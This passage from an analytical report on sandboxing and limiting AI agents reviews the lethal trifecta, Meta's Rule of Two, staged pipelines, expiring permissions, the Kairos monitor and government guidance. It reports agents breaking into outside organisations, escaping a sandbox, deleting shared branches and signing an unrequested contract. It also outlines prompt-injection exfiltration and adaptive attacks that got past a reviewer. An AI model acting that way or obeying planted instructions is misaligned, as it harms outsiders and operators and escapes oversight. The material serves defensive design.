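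Suppose a harmful act would cost the operator $20,000 and outsiders $500,000. With the values above, the allowlist saves the operator an average of $1.60 per task and costs it $2, so leaving the network open is 40 cents cheaper for the operator. But that decision costs outsiders an average of $40 per task. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision.

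An agent's work can also benefit outsiders, but this doesn't necessarily offset the harm it does to others. The people who benefit are often customers, whom the operator can charge, while the victim of a break-in has no contract with the operator and no chance to negotiate beforehand.

Making the operator liable for the damage would correct the calculation. In this example, the operator would prefer the allowlist if it expected to pay more than 1% of the outsiders' losses. But victims have to know what happened to them before they can make a claim. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed its models' break-ins, so without its disclosure neither would have had reason to claim.

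## Granting access by task, data and risk

A company that finds a total block too expensive can still deny its agents most access by deciding job by job, based on what data the agent holds, whose text it reads and what it could do with a connection. Some of these policies still assume the agent's code is hostile, but apply that assumption to smaller pieces of work. Others drop the assumption for agents that an attacker has had no chance to influence, which leaves the company exposed to agents that misbehave without an attacker's involvement.

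### The lethal trifecta

Data theft by prompt injection requires the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content includes any text or image that an attacker could have created. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advised users never to give one agent all three elements of the trifecta.

GitHub's official MCP server, a program that connects agents to GitHub, provided all three at once. An agent using it could read public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents.

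Willison distrusts filters whose makers say they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. He has collected dozens of examples of data theft from real products. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route that carried the data out, which is good evidence for controlling outgoing traffic. But restricting the sandbox's own connections doesn't close every route. If the agent's answer contains a link with stolen data in its address, clicking it sends the data from the user's browser, where the sandbox's network rule doesn't apply.

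This approach still treats any agent that has read untrusted text as hostile code. It aims to prevent data theft by removing one part of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, or the ability to send data out. Blocking network access is one way to do this, but for some jobs it is easier to withhold the private data. The trifecta doesn't cover other kinds of damage, such as a deleted mailbox.

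### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a job needs all three in the same session, the agent shouldn't work on its own, and its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check.

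Meta shows how a mail assistant could give up each property, and gives other examples. The last column adds what each choice leaves open.

| What the agent gives up | Mail assistant | Other example | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent that can change production systems but reads only text from approved authors | The agent's own mistakes, or a trusted sender's stolen account |
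| Private data and sensitive systems | Works in a test environment without real mail | A research agent whose browser has no saved logins | Harm to strangers |
| Acting freely | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant that asks before booking or paying | A person who approves without reading |

Meta's rule drops the hostile-code assumption for the coding agent. It lets the agent have broad power over live systems because the agent is supposed to read only material that no attacker has written. Yet one of Anthropic's agents deleted shared branches with no attacker involved. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

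The rule limits what an attacker can do to the agent's owner through an injection, but it does much less to protect outsiders whom the agent might attack. This is a problem for the research agent, because agents in AISI's hacking exercises had a similar configuration and some of them acted against real people or organisations.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a job. In Meta's example, the agent first researches on the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens those systems. The web pages are still in its context, so an attacker may already be directing it, but it can no longer send out what it reads. The order matters because an agent that read the internal files first would still have them in its context when it went online.

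### Splitting a research job into stages

Many jobs need all three ingredients. Wang and Zheng point out that confining a single sandbox can't separate them when a legitimate step needs all three. They propose dividing the job into stages with different limits, so that the stage exposed to untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content.

Suppose a buyer wants to compare ten suppliers' published laptop prices with the company's own purchase records. A single agent would hold the records, read the suppliers' pages and have a connection. The company could split the work like this:

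1. A download program with no model in it fetches the pages from ten addresses that the buyer supplied. It can reach only those sites and can't open company files.
2. A model reads the pages, with no network connection of its own and no access to company files. It writes a table of suppliers, product codes, prices and dates.
3. An ordinary program discards any row with the wrong form, such as a price that isn't a number or a supplier that isn't on the buyer's list.
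4. A second model compares the remaining rows with the purchase records and writes a report. It has no network connection either.

The download program only copies the pages, so a sentence in them telling AI assistants to send the purchase records somewhere has no effect on it. The model in step 2 might follow that instruction, but it has neither the records nor a connection. The model in step 4 has the records but never reads the page. Both models still receive their prompts through a connection to the provider, and the software outside these steps has to control that connection.

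This applies the hostile-code assumption to individual steps, since the design would still protect the records if an attacker fully controlled the model in step 2. Sandlock enforces such limits in the Linux kernel and joins the stages with pipes, channels that pass one program's output to the next. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of its rules, and all ten came out as intended. In one, a stage could not open a private folder that its neighbour could read. The checks tested only enforcement, so they don't measure how well agents complete a divided job.

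The split can't prevent a false answer. An attacker who controls the reading model could make it report double a competitor's real prices, and step 3 would accept them because they look like prices. Wang and Zheng warn that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe.

Free text is riskier than numbers. If the buyer also wants to compare warranty terms, the table needs a text column, and an instruction could reach the model that holds the records through that column. The model still couldn't send the records anywhere itself, but it could put a link in the report that sends some of them out when the buyer clicks it. The program that displays the report should therefore remove links.

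The design works poorly for research that changes direction. If a supplier's page refers to a price list on another site, the reading stage has to request it from the download program, and an attacker can then influence which addresses the company's machine contacts. Limiting downloads to the original ten sites prevents this but makes the agent much less useful for research. Some work can't be divided at all, such as answering a stranger's question from a confidential contract. Somebody also has to design the stages, because Sandlock enforces whatever division it receives without checking whether it is sensible.

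### Permissions that end with the step

An agent often needs a file or a connection for only a few minutes of a long job. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies the permission that remains afterwards. His system, Portico, sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws each temporary permission when the reason for it ends.

In his main example, an agent has to add a timeout option that affects two source files. It starts with access to the first file, that file's test and the command that runs the test. A written task contract allows it to request the second file. When it does, Portico issues a handle, a token that works only for that file and for a limited period. The agent edits the file, Portico runs the tests, and once they pass the handle stops working. If the agent tries to use it again, Portico blocks the attempt before it has any effect. The agent can't extend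 its own access, because Portico determines whether a subtask is finished from events such as a test result from a process it started itself or an authenticated person's approval, not from the model's statements.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of expiry by comparing Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the work in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, Portico refused all ten times and the other version allowed it all ten times. In six further cases, a model properly used a permission to change files, make version-control changes or open network connections, and then received a planted instruction to use it again. All six harmful actions went through without expiry, and none did with it.

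These perfect scores mostly confirm that the software does what its rules require. Santos-Grueiro describes the six cases as targeted tests, not estimates of how often attacks succeed. The tests also can't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission without a planted instruction.

On a set of coding tasks that often required extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under Portico and 180 under a fixed allowlist, a difference of about ten percentage points. If a finished task is worth $50, that loss comes to roughly $5 a task, more than the $2 total cost of the short allowlist in the earlier break-even example. The comparison somewhat favors the allowlist, because about 8% of its runs went outside the task's declared scope, and a careful company might not have wanted some of those results. A version of Portico that could never extend its initial permissions completed only 21%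 of runs, so most of Portico's usefulness came from having a quick way to request more permissions.

Expiry can keep agents from finishing tasks when the contract is poor. In 42 combinations of model and task on real software projects, agents completed 31 with expiry and all 42 without it. Some contracts withdrew access too early or provided no way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask for it again. Stronger models may cope better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each finished all three further tasks with or without expiry, though three tasks are too few to rely on. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write the contracts, which could be the biggest drawback for a company with varied work.

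Portico treats the model as untrusted throughout, as it would hostile code, and limits its permissions by time as well as by resource. Expiry works well for the right to change a file or open a connection, but withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already read. For confidential text, the company also has to control where the agent can send information afterwards.

### Actions held back until someone checks them

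Some actions look harmless until later steps reveal their purpose. An agent setting up a project might follow an online guide's instructions to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever a developer saves a version of the code. That hook might steal the developer's keys, but many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can wait to see what a file change does before deciding whether to keep it. The agent runs in a microVM, and every file change and network request has to go through a monitor outside it. The monitor puts the hook in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the hook runs and tries to send out a key, the monitor blocks the request. A reviewer, either a person or a second language model, then sees what happened and discards the hook before it reaches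 the real project.

The monitor first applies fixed rules. It refuses anything the operator has forbidden. It releases an action if the details that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, came from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else to the reviewer. File changes can wait for review in the temporary copy, and a request that changes something elsewhere can wait while the agent works with a stand-in reply. The reviewer has to decide on a request to fetch a page before the monitor sends it, because the agent needs the contents.

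Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted prompt injections, using GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer. The strict version of Kairos refuses every action that would otherwise go to the reviewer.

| GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Kairos with a reviewer | 2.7% | 85.1% |
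| Kairos, strict version | No measurable difference from the version with a reviewer | 42.7% |

The strict version, which comes close to denying actions by default, halved the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security. In runs without an attack, the fixed rules alone allowed 83% of actions. Adding the reviewer restored nearly all the lost work, and it wrongly refused only one action in those runs.

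The reviewer helps less against a determined attacker. On a related benchmark, where a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without it. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewer treated the attacker's words in the document as the user's wishes. Hempel and colleagues expect an attacker who knows the reviewer to succeed more often.

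Performance on long jobs also drops when the agent has to keep working on provisional results. On open-ended tasks under attack, the completion rate fell from 55.5% without a defence to 37.1% with Kairos. Jobs that continued past a single held action kept 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%.

These results may not fully carry over to a real deployment. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter passed the agent's actions to Kairos and the scores don't test the microVM. At a real boundary, the monitor receives file operations and network requests instead of labelled actions such as "send email", so it would probably refer more decisions to the reviewer. The agents were also older models. Current ones resist many more injections unaided, so Kairos would have fewer attacks left to prevent.

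Kairos assumes hostile code only for its guarantee that nothing leaves without the monitor's release. That guarantee is meant to hold even if the agent is fully hostile, as long as the isolation holds. For deciding what to release, the design assumes that an agent may obey an attacker but won't disguise the data it handles, because the monitor recognises sensitive data by matching text. The monitor could also release data sent by mistake. If an assistant sending a price list picks the wrong Martin from a trusted address book, the recipient still comes from a trusted source, and the list goes out unless the operator has restricted who may receive it.

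### What governments ask for

Guidance from Singapore's IMDA, the government body for the information, communications and media sector, comes closest to the malware proposal. Its *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* recommends running evaluation agents "in environments treated as untrusted workloads". The other two documents put more weight on limiting access to what the task requires. All three are advisory.

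| Guidance | Main audience | Access | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, after the July break-in | Organisations that run autonomous agents and evaluations | Strict sandboxing, network isolation and few visible files | Log every tool call, command and web request |
| NIST and two other US agencies, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Least privilege, with a strict network allowlist where possible | A monitored gateway for network traffic, and tests of the monitors themselves |
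| Six national cyber agencies, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Least privilege, never broad access, and only low-risk tasks | Continuous monitoring |

IMDA's advice on untrusted workloads is about evaluation agents. Its separate list for organisations that use or host models on AI platforms focuses on short-lived credentials, divided networks and control over any code hidden in datasets. IMDA also asks those who run agents to harden the package registries and caches that a sandbox can reach, since OpenAI's agents got out through one. Citing IMDA to support cutting off an office assistant therefore applies its advice to a kind of agent it wasn't written for.

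NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA, most directly supports denying access by default. Despite the title, its definition covers any system in which a generative model uses tools to act on its own. It advises developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" and to design their controls accordingly. This treats the agent as a skilled adversary without assuming anything about its intent. The ten practices are voluntary, and NIST says they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. NIST defines a control incident as one where neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act, so a successful prompt injection doesn't count. Meta's rule focuses on prompt injection instead, so a company that followed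 only one of the two would overlook a large part of the risk.

For ordinary organisations, the main official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also signed. Its central recommendation is least privilege. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its access, and can change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal. The guidance also warns about software that checks permission at start-up and keeps relying on that result, the problem Portico addresses.

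The agencies go further than most supporters of allowlists by limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out a mail assistant with access to a real mailbox, however good its sandbox. Many companies will ignore that advice, because working with private data is a main reason to have an agent. CISA and the National Security Agency helped write both the May and October documents, and they ask the laboratories whose agents are most likely to escape to use a strict network allowlist. That fits a policy of matching restrictions to risk better than it fits a single rule for every agent.

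### Judging whether an action belongs to the task

Companies that sell agents argue that a sandbox addresses too narrow a problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, and the agent uses the payment system every day. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would probably refer this to a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover the case.

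No network rule would catch this, so OpenAI recommends tying an agent's authority to its task. The agent gets short-lived credentials for particular resources, and a sensitive action requires a new permission or stronger approval. OpenAI also suggests asking what the most serious action is that an agent can complete before somebody else has to decide. The answer is useful for comparing two agents because it includes the harm they can do through permitted connections. OpenAI has a commercial interest in companies giving agents more work, but it doesn't propose removing the sandbox and still recommends controls on outgoing traffic.

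The weakness is that someone has to decide whether an action belongs to the task. A fixed rule can cover the cases a company foresees, for example by sending every new contract to the finance department. For the rest, the company needs a person or another model to judge, and both make mistakes. Anthropic's classifier and Kairos's reviewer sometimes misjudged what the user had agreed to. Judging intent therefore relies on the same kind of probabilistic checks that led people to want a firm boundary.

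How much this matters depends on what the reviewer is allowed to decide. In Kairos, the reviewer can release only actions that the fixed rules leave open, so it can't overrule a refusal. This limits the harm a mistaken or manipulated reviewer can do if the operator has written rules that refuse the worst actions. The benchmark policies contained no such rules, so the 8.8% attack success rate was measured without that protection. For the invoice agent, the finance department could forbid new contracts and leave a model to judge whether an unusual invoice matches its purchase order. A wrong judgment could still cost the company the price of an invoice, but it couldn't commit the company to a contract.
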